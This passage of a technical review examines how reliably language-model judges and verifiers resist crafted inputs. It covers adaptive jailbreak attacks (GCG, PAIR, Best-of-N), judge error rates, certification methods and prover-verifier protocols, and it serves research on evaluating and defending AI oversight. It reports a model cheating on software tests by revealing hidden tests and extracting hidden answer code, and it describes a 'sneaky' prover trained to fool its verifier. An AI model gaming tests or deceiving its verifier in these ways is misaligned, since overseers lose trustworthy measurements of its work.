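If the software samples the judge's verdict, one acceptance of an input proves only that the probability of accepting it is above zero. Suppose a judge has a 5% chance of accepting each of 1,000 flawed proofs, and a tester runs it once on each. The judge will accept about 50, but those 50 are no more misleading than the rest. The tester therefore needs to run the judge again on the accepted proofs and count only the new runs. If the judge accepts one of these proofs in 18 of 20 new runs, the tester can be 95% confident that its probability of acceptance is at least 72%.

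The tester also has to check that the claim is still false after the attack, since a judge makes no error by accepting a proof that the attack has repaired or a reply from which it has removed the harmful content. Two annotators examined 80 of the replies that had changed the verdicts of Gao's judges and found all 80 still harmful, after initially disagreeing on five. In two of those five, a polite refusal at the start of the reply had misled one of the annotators, just as it had misled the judges.

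A failed search proves much less, because a better search might have succeeded. HarmBench's judge, a classifier trained to recognise harmful replies, had a clean accuracy of 90.1% on Gao's data. A few fixed additions flipped only 3.4% of its correct "harmful" verdicts. A search through a library of such additions, guided by the judge's own probabilities, flipped one of 15. A stronger search that used the judge's internal workings flipped 21 of 30, or 70%.

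The 70% figure is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve on those 30 replies, because a longer search might have fooled the judge on some of the remaining nine. As an estimate for similar replies, 70% has a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 86%. A developer who had tested only the fixed additions would have thought this judge robust.

### Why tests must adapt to the defence

The easiest robustness test is to run a judge on a public collection of inputs that fooled earlier models. A weak judge can still score well, because its developers may have trained it on those inputs or similar ones. Passing shows that the judge resists old attacks, but an attacker can change tactics against the new judge.

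Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a convincing test needs an attacker who knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it. They broke 12 published defences against jailbreaks and related attacks, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. These defences mostly protect chat models and agents rather than judges, but the same argument applies to testing judges.

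The history of image classifiers supports them. Researchers repeatedly published defences at leading conferences that others then broke with variants of simple, known attacks. Programs usually find weaknesses in image classifiers faster than people do, but expert humans still often outperform automatic methods at attacking language models. Nasr and colleagues therefore also ran a competition with over 500 participants, and checked every successful attack by hand to make sure it hadn't merely fooled the scoring system.

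They gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence works at all, not how much computing power it takes to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of ordinary processors can overcome in 24 hours isn't secure in the way that encryption is. A developer might reasonably reply that the amount of computing power matters, since few users of a homework grader would rent a cluster to pass an exercise. Reporting results at several levels of computing power would show both whether a defence can be broken and how much power that takes.

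An attacker who can see the judge's probabilities can tell when a change is helping, but one who sees only "accept" or "reject" may learn almost nothing from 100 rejections. A useful report would therefore give the number of false claims tested and the full attack budget, including what the attacker could see.

An attack's measured success also depends on how the attacker divides compute between improving a prompt and drawing replies to it. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) compared jailbreaks using equal amounts of compute. Most methods use nearly all of it to improve one prompt and then draw a single reply. Drawing more replies raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points and sometimes changed which chat model looked safest. A related paper, *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues,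 2025), warns that inconsistent test procedures can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly.

### No failures in n trials

Even a well-designed test covers only a finite number of inputs. One way to draw a wider conclusion is to pick false claims at random from a known distribution. Suppose the judge's average false acceptance rate on that distribution is p. The probability that it makes no mistake in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

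p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a judge correctly rejects 300 randomly chosen false claims, the tester can be 95% confident that the judge's average false acceptance rate is below about 1%. With 3,000 claims and no false acceptances, the bound is about 0.1%. A single false acceptance among n claims raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

The bound applies to the average rate, not the maximum. If the judge always accepts one flawed proof that makes up one in 100,000 of the false claims, its soundness error is 1, but 3,000 random trials will miss that proof 97% of the time.

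The trials must also be independent. Running the judge 3,000 times on one false claim measures its error rate on that claim only. The bound is also invalid if the developer uses the failures to fix the judge and then reports a perfect score on the same claims.

To show that a judge wrongly accepts fewer than one false claim in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. In 2026, Kim, Gu and colleagues found that three language models' failures on school-style mathematics problems were systematic rather than random. They therefore concentrated their tests on the kinds of problem the models tended to fail, which cut the number of runs by a factor of up to 156. This method makes a small failure rate easier to estimate, but the estimate is still an average across problems.

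### Forecasting rarer failures

A second method uses the near misses in a small test to predict the failures in a larger one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) developed it for chat models that may give out dangerous information. If a model refuses a request 999 times in 1,000, an ordinary test with one reply per request will probably record a refusal. Sampling many replies, or reading the model's probabilities, reveals the 0.1% chance that it complies. The highest of these chances across a test set indicate how likely the model is to comply with the worst request in a larger set.

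To apply this to a judge, let p(x) be the probability that it accepts a false claim x. The method converts each p(x) to a score, ψ = −log(−log p(x)), which rises as p(x) rises. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of claims that score above ψ, then

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

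for large ψ, where a and b are constants and a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer claims.

Each time the number of claims grows tenfold, −log p shrinks by a constant factor. Suppose the judge has a 0.01% chance of accepting the worst false claim in a typical set of 100, and a 0.1% chance for the worst in 1,000. Then −log p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. If the pattern continues, the chance will be about 0.6% for the worst claim in 10,000, 2% for the worst in 100,000, and 5% for the worst in a million.

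The forecasts were useful but rough. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological instructions to predict the highest probability of one specific harmful answer to any single request among 10,000 to 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the other predictions must have been very far off. Overall, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the data.

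The method assumes that the larger set comes from the same distribution as the test. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt to the model, and no more than a thousandfold increase in scale. A developer could reasonably use the method to estimate how often a judge will fail on ordinary submissions next year. It can't predict what a solver will find by learning from each rejection, because those later submissions no longer come from the distribution the developer tested. The method also forecasts probabilities, so a developer whose judge takes the most probable verdict would need to predict when p(x) passes one half.

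### What certification can prove

Certification replaces the forecast with a mathematical bound that covers every input within a stated scope. So far, that scope has been narrow.

Randomised smoothing certifies that small changes to an input won't change a verdict. The software makes many randomly altered copies of the input, runs the judge on each, and returns the majority verdict. For text, it can make the copies by hiding words at random. A changed word can then affect the judge's verdict only on copies where it isn't hidden.

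For example, suppose each copy of a flawed proof shows each word with probability 20%, and the judge rejects 90% of the copies. If an attacker replaces two words, at least one of them appears in 1 − 0.8² = 36% of copies. Even if the judge accepted all of those, it would still reject at least 90 − 36 = 54%, so the majority verdict can't change. With three replaced words, the guaranteed share of rejections drops to about 41%, so the majority verdict is no longer guaranteed.

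This guarantee covers every choice of two replacement words, including ones nobody has tried, but not the rewriting of a whole paragraph. A judge that sees only a fifth of the words probably can't check a mathematical argument, and showing it more words weakens the guarantee. The guarantee certifies only that the verdict is stable, not that it is correct, so a flawed proof that the judge confidently accepts could receive the same certificate.

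Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, take a different approach by fixing the prompt completely and examining a model's possible responses to it. They want to know the probability that the response has some property, such as not being toxic. Estimating this from samples can miss rare responses, so BEAVER, their program, searches through the responses systematically:

1. It starts with an empty response and asks the model for the probability of every possible next token.
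2. It picks the most probable unfinished response and extends it in the same way.
3. When a response is complete, an automatic rule checks whether it has the property.
4. The total probability of the responses that pass is a lower bound. Adding the probability of everything not yet checked gives an upper bound.

For a judge, the prompt would contain the instructions and one flawed solution, and the property would be that the response rejects the solution. Suppose the complete responses BEAVER has found include rejections with a total probability of 62% and acceptances with a total of 25%. The remaining 13% is unresolved, so the judge's probability of accepting this solution must be between 25% and 38%. One step is enough if the judge answers with a single word, but if it writes a long analysis first, the number of possible responses grows far too quickly to enumerate.

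Wadhwa and colleagues tested chat models, not judges, on responses of at most 32 tokens. They called a prompt risky if the model had more than a 10% chance of giving a bad response. On toxicity, BEAVER certified as risky up to 7.6 times as many prompts as a sampling method did with the same budget. But on a test of insecure code, it left 120 to 161 of the 300 prompts unclassified, depending on the model.

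Certifying a random sample of prompts with BEAVER also gives a confidence interval for the share of the whole distribution that is risky. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in a privacy test were risky for each of the five models. Like the 3/n rule, this result bounds a share of the distribution and does not cover prompts outside it.

The certificate also depends on the rule that checks each response. For toxicity, that rule was another classifier, Detoxify, with a fixed threshold. If Detoxify misses some toxic text, BEAVER will count that text as safe in an otherwise correct proof. The bound is therefore sound with respect to Detoxify's verdicts, but it does not show that those verdicts are right.

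### What happens when a judge scores the attacks?

Most jailbreak tests depend on judges in the same way. A researcher claims that an attack obtained a harmful reply, and a judge accepts or rejects that claim. A false acceptance occurs when the judge labels a harmless reply harmful, whereas the dangerous error for a safety filter is to label a harmful reply harmless. If an attack produces many harmless replies that the judge labels harmful, it will look more effective than it is.

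*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how often this happens. The team chose 100 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a standard collection, and used them on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They obtained replies in five ways:

- asking directly, many times
- GCG, an automatic search for text to add to the request
- GCG-REINFORCE, a version of that search that uses a judge's scores as feedback
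- PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request
- Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 randomly altered requests and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful

People then scored replies from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the study counted scores of 3 or more as harmful. The scale measures whether the model tried to comply, so instructions that wouldn't work still count as harmful. The team labelled 2,370 replies, and paid annotators labelled 4,272. A check of 90 assignments found 95% agreement on whether a reply was harmful.

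Four judges assessed the same replies: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's judge, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. Most of the analysis used a balanced set of 2,746 replies, half of them harmful for each combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was only slightly higher, though the preprint gives it as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

Accuracy also varied with the attack, the model that wrote the reply and the topic, and these effects combined in unpredictable ways. HarmBench's judge was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to direct requests and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Replies from smaller models were slightly harder to judge on average. A judge that does well on one model's replies may therefore do badly on another's, even if the attack is the same.

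A poor choice of threshold could cause low accuracy, so the study also measured how well the judges ranked the replies. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful reply scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. On Llama-3.1-8B's replies, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG, which is close to random, so no threshold would make it a good judge of these replies.

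Some of the preprint's figures are inconsistent. It mostly gives the number of labelled replies as 6,642, but once as 6,442. The correct number must be 6,642, because it is the sum of 2,370 and 4,272 and also appears in the abstract of the version at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

The preprint also reports 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless replies as 22%. These percentages don't match the counts, since 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. They were most likely swapped, because the preprint also says that the number of replies falls as the harm score rises. The ICML abstract gives no percentages, so it can't confirm this.

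### Correcting a success rate

The study corrects a reported jailbreak success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are truly harmful. Suppose attack A has a reported success rate of 90% and attack B has 60%, but the judge's precision is 20% on A's replies and 70% on B's. The corrected rates are 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% for A and 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% for B, so B is the more effective attack even though its reported rate is lower. *A Coin Flip for Safety* highlights a similar case, in which Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

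The correction removes false successes but doesn't add the real ones that the judge missed. In Gao's data, Qwen2.5-7B flagged about 50 of the 596 replies with a precision of 94%. The correction lowers its reported rate from 8.4% to 7.9%, although the true rate was about 45%.

Precision also depends on the share of replies that are harmful, so a value measured on one attack may be wrong for another. The older correction for average errors described earlier, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls the Rogan–Gladen estimator, avoids this problem. It gives the true rate as θ = (r − f)/(g − f), where r is the reported rate, g is the share of true claims the judge accepts and f is the share of false claims it accepts. HarmBench's judge had a precision of 83.5% on Gao's data, and the published figures imply g = 97.4% and f = 16%. The middle row of the table shows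 that dataset, where the true rate was about 45%. The other two rows show hypothetical attacks.

| Reported success rate | Multiplied by precision | Rogan–Gladen estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 5% |
| 53% | 44% | 45% |
| 90% | 75% | 91% |

Using a fixed precision overstates the success of the weak attack and understates that of the strong one. The Rogan–Gladen estimate can also be wrong, because it assumes that g and f are the same for every attack. The differences between attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety* cast doubt on that assumption, so a tester would have to label some replies from each attack.

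The third weakness concerns attacks that produce many replies to one request. If a fifth of flagged replies are truly harmful, an attack that stops at the first flagged reply succeeds 20% of the time. If it collects ten flagged replies and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes this point and recommends collecting several flagged replies per request. Its ranking of Best-of-N as the least effective attack therefore applies to tests that stop at the first flagged reply.

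### Are judges really no better than a coin flip?

The headline result depends heavily on which replies people labelled. To save money, the team labelled only the replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, since most attacks fail and most replies are obvious refusals. But this filter removed the replies that are easiest for judges to classify.

An exact copy of StrongREJECT, used as a fifth judge, would flag every reply in the balanced set, because the set contains only replies that StrongREJECT flagged. Half of them are harmless, so its accuracy would be 50%, even if it were 99% accurate on all the replies that the attacks produced. Any judge that tends to make the same mistakes as StrongREJECT will also score close to 50%.

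A judge can be nearly random on the replies that StrongREJECT flags and still have high accuracy overall. Suppose the attacks had produced 10,000 replies, of which StrongREJECT flagged 1,000. If another judge is right about 55% of the flagged replies and 98% of the others, its overall accuracy is 93.7%. These numbers are invented because the study didn't label the unflagged replies.

Gao's result for HarmBench's judge fits this explanation. The judge was 90.1% accurate on 596 replies from many attacks and models, none of which had been filtered by another judge. HarmBench's makers used this same set to validate the judge, so it may be unusually favourable. The judge's accuracy on all the replies in a new attack could well be lower than 90%, but we can't tell from the filtered data how much lower.

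The AUROC results are harder to dismiss. StrongREJECT's scores vary even among the replies it flags, so an exact copy of StrongREJECT could still rank those replies better than chance. Removing the clear refusals makes ranking harder for any judge, but JailJudge's AUROC of 0.48 means it ranked the remaining replies no better than chance.

Errors in the human labels could also make the judges look worse. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that comparing a judge with imperfect labels measures its agreement with the annotators rather than its correctness. The effect is probably small here. If annotators mislabeled one in 20 harmful replies and one in 20 harmless ones, the true share of harmful replies would be 18.5% instead of the measured 21.6%, and most of the replies that StrongREJECT flagged would still be harmless.

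That low precision is the study's strongest result, and the filter doesn't undermine it, because precision is calculated only from flagged replies. Precision also limits what a search such as Best-of-N can achieve if it stops at the first flagged reply, as in Iyengar's formula. The same figure can't be calculated for the other four judges, because the study left out replies that they flagged and StrongREJECT didn't.

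The four judges often made the same mistakes, which limits how many of one judge's errors a second can catch. The study found 971 replies on which at most one judge was right. If the judges' errors had been independent, with accuracies between 53% and 57%, we would expect about 590 to 740 such replies, or 22–27% of the balanced set. Three of the judges had overall accuracies of 51% to 59%, but were right only 17% to 30% of the time when the other three judges were all wrong.

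The filter probably accounts for some of this overlap too, since a harmless reply that fooled StrongREJECT is likely to look harmful to similar judges. Wrong labels could add to it, because an annotator's mistake makes all four judges seem to fail together. Even so, the overlap suggests that a second judge used to check what the first one flagged may repeat its mistakes. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong, and averaging their scores didn't produce a clear correlation with the human ratings.

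The study also kept only the 41 of 100 requests that judges found easiest, which raised average accuracy to 70%. Some of that increase comes from using the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement, so accuracy on new replies to those requests may be lower. A benchmark of easy cases makes comparisons between attacks more reliable but leaves out the harms that judges are most likely to get wrong.

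## Which remedies restore soundness, and what do they assume?

When crafted inputs fool a judge, its developer can try to make it harder to fool through retraining, longer reasoning, abstention or juries. These methods often reduce false acceptances but rarely limit the worst case. The developer can instead give the judge something to check that persuasion can't affect. This can limit the worst case, but only for claims of a suitable form.

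### Training on the failures that were found

One remedy is to train the judge on inputs that previously fooled it, now labeled correctly. This worked for Master-RM on inputs similar to those it was trained on. The remedy assumes that future failures will resemble past ones.

Researchers can test that assumption by designing new attacks after a repair, and the results so far are discouraging. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks broke most of the defences they were tried on, and each time Lyu and colleagues blocked one flaw, their solver moved on to another. Neither result settles the question for judges, because most of Nasr's targets weren't judges and Lyu's repair was a fixed rule, whereas a retrained judge might also learn to reject similar answers.

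A developer can estimate how much a search has missed. Suppose testers find 200 failures and sort them by kind, and 30 are the only example of their kind. A standard statistical rule, the Good–Turing estimate, then predicts that about 30/200, or 15%, of the next failures from the same search will be of a new kind. If only two of the 200 were the only example of their kind, the figure would be 1%. But the estimate doesn't apply to a different attacker, or to the judge after retraining.

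People who took no part in building a repair must therefore still test it by searching for attacks that defeat it. If the developer then trains on the attacks they find, new attackers must test the next version.

### Longer reasoning

Reasoning before a verdict seems to help some judges resist pressure. *Jagged Judges* tested Grok 4.1 with and without reasoning. Averaged over all tasks and challenges, the version with reasoning kept 81% of its verdicts and the version without it kept 65%. Comparing these two versions isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing models from different companies, although the versions may also differ in ways other than reasoning.

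The benefit did not extend to binary detection of AI-written text, where the reasoning version kept 52% of its verdicts, compared with 64% for the non-reasoning version. Thinking longer may help little when a judge has only stylistic hints to go on. These figures measure stability rather than soundness, since a judge can keep a wrong verdict.

Reasoning can also make a judge easier to fool. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, asking for reasoning and taking a majority of five verdicts tripled the rate at which one judge accepted answers with no content. Developers cannot count on a model to find its own mistakes when told to look again, either. Zhang and colleagues cite work from 2024 that found no reliable evidence that models can correct themselves on general tasks using only their own feedback.

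### Abstention

A judge could abstain when it is unsure and pass the case to a person. This can't increase false acceptances, as long as an abstention never counts as acceptance and the person is at least as hard to fool as the judge. How much it helps depends on how often the judge is unsure about the claims it would otherwise get wrong.

Uncertainty is hard to measure in a language model. According to *Jagged Judges*, confidence ratings from models tend to be too high, and repeating the question takes more computation but produces similar overconfidence. The probability the model assigns to the word that gives its verdict is another possible signal, but many companies no longer reveal it, and it is less informative if the model has reasoned to a conclusion first. Disagreement among several judges is a more promising signal.

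### Two findings about juries

Research on juries seems mixed. In *Jagged Judges*, a challenge changed fewer verdicts when the majority among nine judges was larger. But in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, four judges were almost unanimous but usually wrong about the replies to some requests.

The second study measured agreement with a score, 1 − H(p), where p is the share of judges that call a reply harmful and

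H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1 for agreement, a three-to-one split about 0.19, and an even split 0. High average agreement on the replies to a request didn't reliably mean that the judges were right about them.

Both findings can be true of the same jury, because one is about whether verdicts change and the other is about whether they are correct. Suppose each of nine judges scores a claim and accepts it if the score is above zero. Each score is a margin m, which is the same for all nine judges, plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. A challenge lowers each score by 1.

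| Common margin m | Chance that all nine judges accept | Chance that a challenge flips an accepting judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 55% |
| 2 | 81% | 14% |

Agreement predicts stability here because both depend on the margin, m. But the calculation doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. The margin could be large because a proof is good, or because the same confident wording causes all nine judges to err.

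The choice of items probably exaggerates the difference between the two findings. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used only replies that another judge had flagged as harmful, and most of those were harmless, so replies that mislead several judges at once were probably over-represented. Agreement among judges may be more reliable on ordinary replies. Still, a developer should use a jury mainly to find split cases for a person to review, and shouldn't assume that the unanimous ones are safe.

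If a jury passes a claim only when every judge accepts it, its soundness error is no higher than that of its soundest member, because the claim's chance of passing can't exceed its chance with any single judge. A majority vote doesn't guarantee this, since two weak judges can outvote a strong one. But the guarantee means little if every judge has a soundness error near 1, and each added judge gives a correct claim another chance to fail. A developer also can't use the theorem on repeated runs to derive an error rate from a jury's agreement because, as Lu notes, correlated judge calls don't meet the theorem's independence condition.

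### Tests enforce only their specification

An exact test can withstand a search that would defeat a model judge. In an experiment with small logic programs, Lu had a checker run each candidate on every possible input, of which there were 256 for the larger programs, so no wrong program could pass. A search that tried candidates in a fixed order needed 1,094 checks on average, while one that used each failed input to rule out further candidates needed about ten.

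Learning from rejections can lead a solver to a false acceptance sooner when the judge is a model, but with Lu's checker it only led to the correct program sooner. Exhaustive testing quickly becomes impractical, however, because each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of inputs, which exceeds a billion with 30 variables.

Most software tests cover only a few inputs, so an agent may pass them without doing the task. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, encountered this problem in June when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

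eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions in some runs to reveal hidden tests. In another case, it extracted hidden source code that contained information about the expected answer. METR's standard method, which counts flagged behaviour as failure, gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate rose to more than 270 hours depending on how METR treated the cheating. METR considers none of these figures reliable.

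The estimate varied because success could mean either that the tests passed or that the agent solved the problem, and a run that copied the hidden answer meets only the first definition. Enforcing the second, stricter definition requires a person or model to detect cheating. Any cheating they miss counts as success, so the overall measurement is only as sound as the detection, even if the tests are exact.

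### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

Proof assistants such as Lean, which are programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language, have a similar gap. A flawed proof can't pass the check, but someone first has to translate the theorem into that language, and the translation may be wrong.

For example, a function f is bounded if there is a number C such that f(n) ≤ C for every n. Suppose a translator swaps the order and writes that for every n there is a number C such that f(n) ≤ C. This is true of every function, since C can be f(n). A solver could then give a valid proof that an unbounded function is "bounded".

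In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) call such a change of meaning semantic drift, which is different from the verdict drift discussed so far. They identify four kinds, including swapped quantifiers like these and missing hypotheses. In a pilot study of 400 translations by a language model, the four kinds accounted for 94% of the drift that people labelled.

Their method compares the consequences of the original statement and its translation:

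1. A language model reads the original theorem and writes related statements, called probes, with predictions about how each should relate to a faithful translation.
2. Another translation step puts the probes into Lean.
3. Lean tries to prove whether the candidate translation implies each probe, or each probe implies the candidate.
4. The software compares the results with the predictions and accepts the translation, rejects it or sends it to a person.

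In the example, a useful probe would be "f(n) does not grow without limit", which follows from the correct translation but not from the swapped one. The tests have to run in both directions because a stronger theorem implies everything the original does, and the extra strength would otherwise go unnoticed.

On 2,183 pairs of statements, the method detected 89.6% of the drifted translations and wrongly flagged 3% of the faithful ones. A language model judge detected 63.3% of the drifted translations, and a check only that the formal statement was well formed detected 41.2%.

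A theorem also supports the method, but it assumes that Lean can settle every probe. If one probe exposes a given kind of drift with probability α, then (1/α)·log(1/δ) probes detect it with probability at least 1 − δ. Mohammad and Sheikh estimate that α is 0.31 for the hardest kind, so 15 probes should miss it at most 1% of the time. In practice, Lean fails to find about 7% of the available proofs in 30 seconds, which lowers the guarantee with k probes to 1 − δ − 0.07k. For 15 probes, that is below zero, so the measured 89.6% is much better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

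Language models also write and translate the probes, so the method still depends on their judgment. When Mohammad and Sheikh used the method's score to choose among translations, the rate of drifted output fell by 47%, but stronger selection on the same score could favour errors that the probes miss.

### Evidence from local checks

Zhang and colleagues propose a protocol that limits false acceptance without requiring the reviewer to trust, or fully understand, the prover's argument. Their example is a conference schedule that a language model claims has no conflicts. A person reviews it as follows:

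1. Before the conversation, the reviewer lists every requirement, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once.
2. In each round, the reviewer picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records.
3. If the check fails, the reviewer rejects the schedule.
4. If it passes, the reviewer multiplies an evidence value, which starts at 1, by 1/q̄. Here q̄ is the highest probability with which a false claim passes one check.
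5. The reviewer accepts once the evidence reaches 1/δ, and rejects if the allotted rounds run out first.

Let c be the lowest chance that the reviewer carries out a check correctly, and q the highest chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly. Then q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q), assuming the worst case, in which a false claim always passes a check the reviewer gets wrong.

The soundness theorem follows from a fact about betting. In each round, the evidence for a false claim is multiplied by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise falls to zero, so its expected value never rises. A gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. Likewise, the evidence for a false claim has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ.

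This holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power and adapts every reply to the conversation so far, and the rounds don't need to be independent. The reviewer can also ask follow-up questions, but these count as evidence only if there is a justified limit on false passes. One solution is to mix them with random checks at a probability fixed in advance and give each passed round less weight.

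Adding rounds makes the protocol sounder but lowers its completeness, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim. If an honest prover gives an adequate answer with probability a, and the reviewer checks it correctly with probability c, that chance is (ac)ᴷ after K rounds.

The values of q, c and a need to be justified. In the schedule, random selection determines q. The value of c is harder to justify, because it must hold for every prover, including one that gives accurate answers in a form designed to confuse the reviewer. An average success rate from a user study wouldn't be enough. The same requirement applies if a language model does the checking.

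### One fault among twenty requirements

Suppose a schedule violates exactly one of its 20 requirements, and the reviewer makes no mistakes. A check of one randomly chosen requirement misses the fault with probability 0.95. If the reviewer draws from the full list each time, the chance of missing it is 5.1% after 58 rounds and 4.8% after 59, so it takes 59 rounds to bring the error below 5%.

Checking each of the 20 requirements once takes about a third as many checks as 59 random draws and finds the fault every time. Random draws often repeat requirements already checked, so 59 draws cover only about 19 of the 20 on average.

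Checking the full list is still better if the reviewer carries out each check correctly 99% of the time. Random checking now takes 60 rounds, which guarantees a 0.99⁶⁰, or 55%, chance of accepting a correct schedule. Going through the list once guarantees an 82% chance of accepting a correct one, with at most a 1% chance of accepting the faulty schedule.

Longer lists of requirements make random checks even less practical. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, with 100 requirements and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the reviewer would need 332 passed checks. If only one round in five used a random requirement, the reviewer would need 1,663.

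Random checks work well when a false claim has many faults. If 5% of a million requirements fail, checking 59 at random will miss every fault less than 5% of the time. But soundness must hold for every false claim, including one with a single fault, so the ideal check would make even that fault likely to show up.

### Checking a matrix product

Freivalds' test, published in 1977, does this for matrix multiplication. A prover submits a matrix C and claims that it equals A × B. To keep the numbers small, this example uses arithmetic with only 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. The verifier checks the claim without multiplying A by B. It picks a random column t of zeros and ones, computes Bt and then A(Bt), and compares the result with Ct.

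Modulo 2, the matrices A = [1 1; 0 1] and B = [1 0; 1 1], with semicolons between rows, have the product [0 1; 1 1], but the prover claims that it is [0 1; 1 0]. If the random column t has entries t₁ and t₂, multiplying it by the true product gives (t₂, t₁ + t₂), while multiplying it by the false one gives (t₂, t₁). These differ whenever t₂ = 1, which is true for two of the four possible columns, so the test has a 50% chance of catching this single wrong entry.

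The same argument works for larger matrices. If any entry of C is wrong, changing the matching entry of t always changes whether the two results differ in that row. At least half of all columns therefore expose the error. After five rounds with fresh random columns, a false product passes with probability at most 1/32, or about 3%. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, five rounds take about 15 million multiplications, while multiplying the matrices the usual way takes a billion.

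Adding rounds also protects the verifier against repeated attempts. If a solver submits 100 false products, up to about three would pass on average with five rounds each. With 11 rounds, each passes with probability at most 1/2,048, so the chance that any of the 100 passes is below 5%. The verifier does only about twice the work per product to withstand a hundred times as many attempts. However, the solver must commit to its claimed product C before it sees the random columns, or it could choose errors that those columns don't reveal.

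A person who carries out the test can make mistakes, which changes the best number of rounds. Zhang and colleagues modelled a review of 20-by-20 matrices that had to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. Five was the only number of rounds that met both targets. Four rounds left the bound on false acceptance at 6.5%, while six or more lowered the guaranteed acceptance of true claims below 90%. Multiplying the matrices directly gave a false-acceptance bound of 6.2%, but it would have met both targets if its assumed mental effort were halved. The example illustrates the theorem but doesn't show how well people would do, because no human has tried either procedure.

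### When the verifier is a language model

In their two stress tests, Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correct answer to each of the 198 GPQA questions and told it to argue for a wrong one. They didn't tell the verifier, Claude Haiku 4.5, about these instructions. In the first test, Haiku accepted 12 of the wrong answers (6.1%). In the second, they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and to make its defence convincing, and Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

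These rates look low, but Haiku accepted sincere errors more often than deliberate ones. Without any instruction to deceive, it accepted 7 of Sonnet's 47 wrong first answers, or 15%. Sedoc and colleagues' earlier figures for the same pair, from Prover-Verifier Deliberation, imply a share of about half.

Part of the reason may be that sincere errors occur on hard questions, where Haiku is also weaker, while the deliberate errors included easy questions. The theorem doesn't apply to these conversations because Haiku didn't follow prescribed checks or keep count of the evidence.

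### Training models to give checkable answers

A developer can also train the prover to make its answers easier to verify. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small verifier alongside a larger prover on school mathematics. In some rounds, the prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted. In others, it played a "sneaky" role and earned reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The verifier then trained on both kinds of solution.

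As training went on, people with limited time became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions but worse at checking the sneaky prover's. The training made honest work easier to check without making people sounder judges. To guarantee soundness, the verifier would have to withstand every possible prover, and training exposes it to only some of them.

Self-proving models (Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum) use a fixed verifier instead. People write it in advance as an ordinary algorithm with a proof of soundness, and the model learns to produce answers along with evidence that the algorithm accepts. Zhang and colleagues point out that soundness is guaranteed for every input and every prover, while the model's success at convincing the verifier is guaranteed only on average over a distribution of inputs.

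For example, suppose a model claims that the greatest common divisor of 91 and 35 is 7. The verifier checks that 7 divides both numbers and that 2 × 91 − 5 × 35 = 7. Any number that divides both 91 and 35 must also divide 2 × 91 − 5 × 35, so no common divisor can be larger than 7. If the model fails to find multipliers such as 2 and −5, the verifier will reject a true answer, but it will never accept a false one, however the model was trained. This approach requires a verifier already proved sound, and most questions people ask a language model don't have one.

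### What debate assumes about the judge

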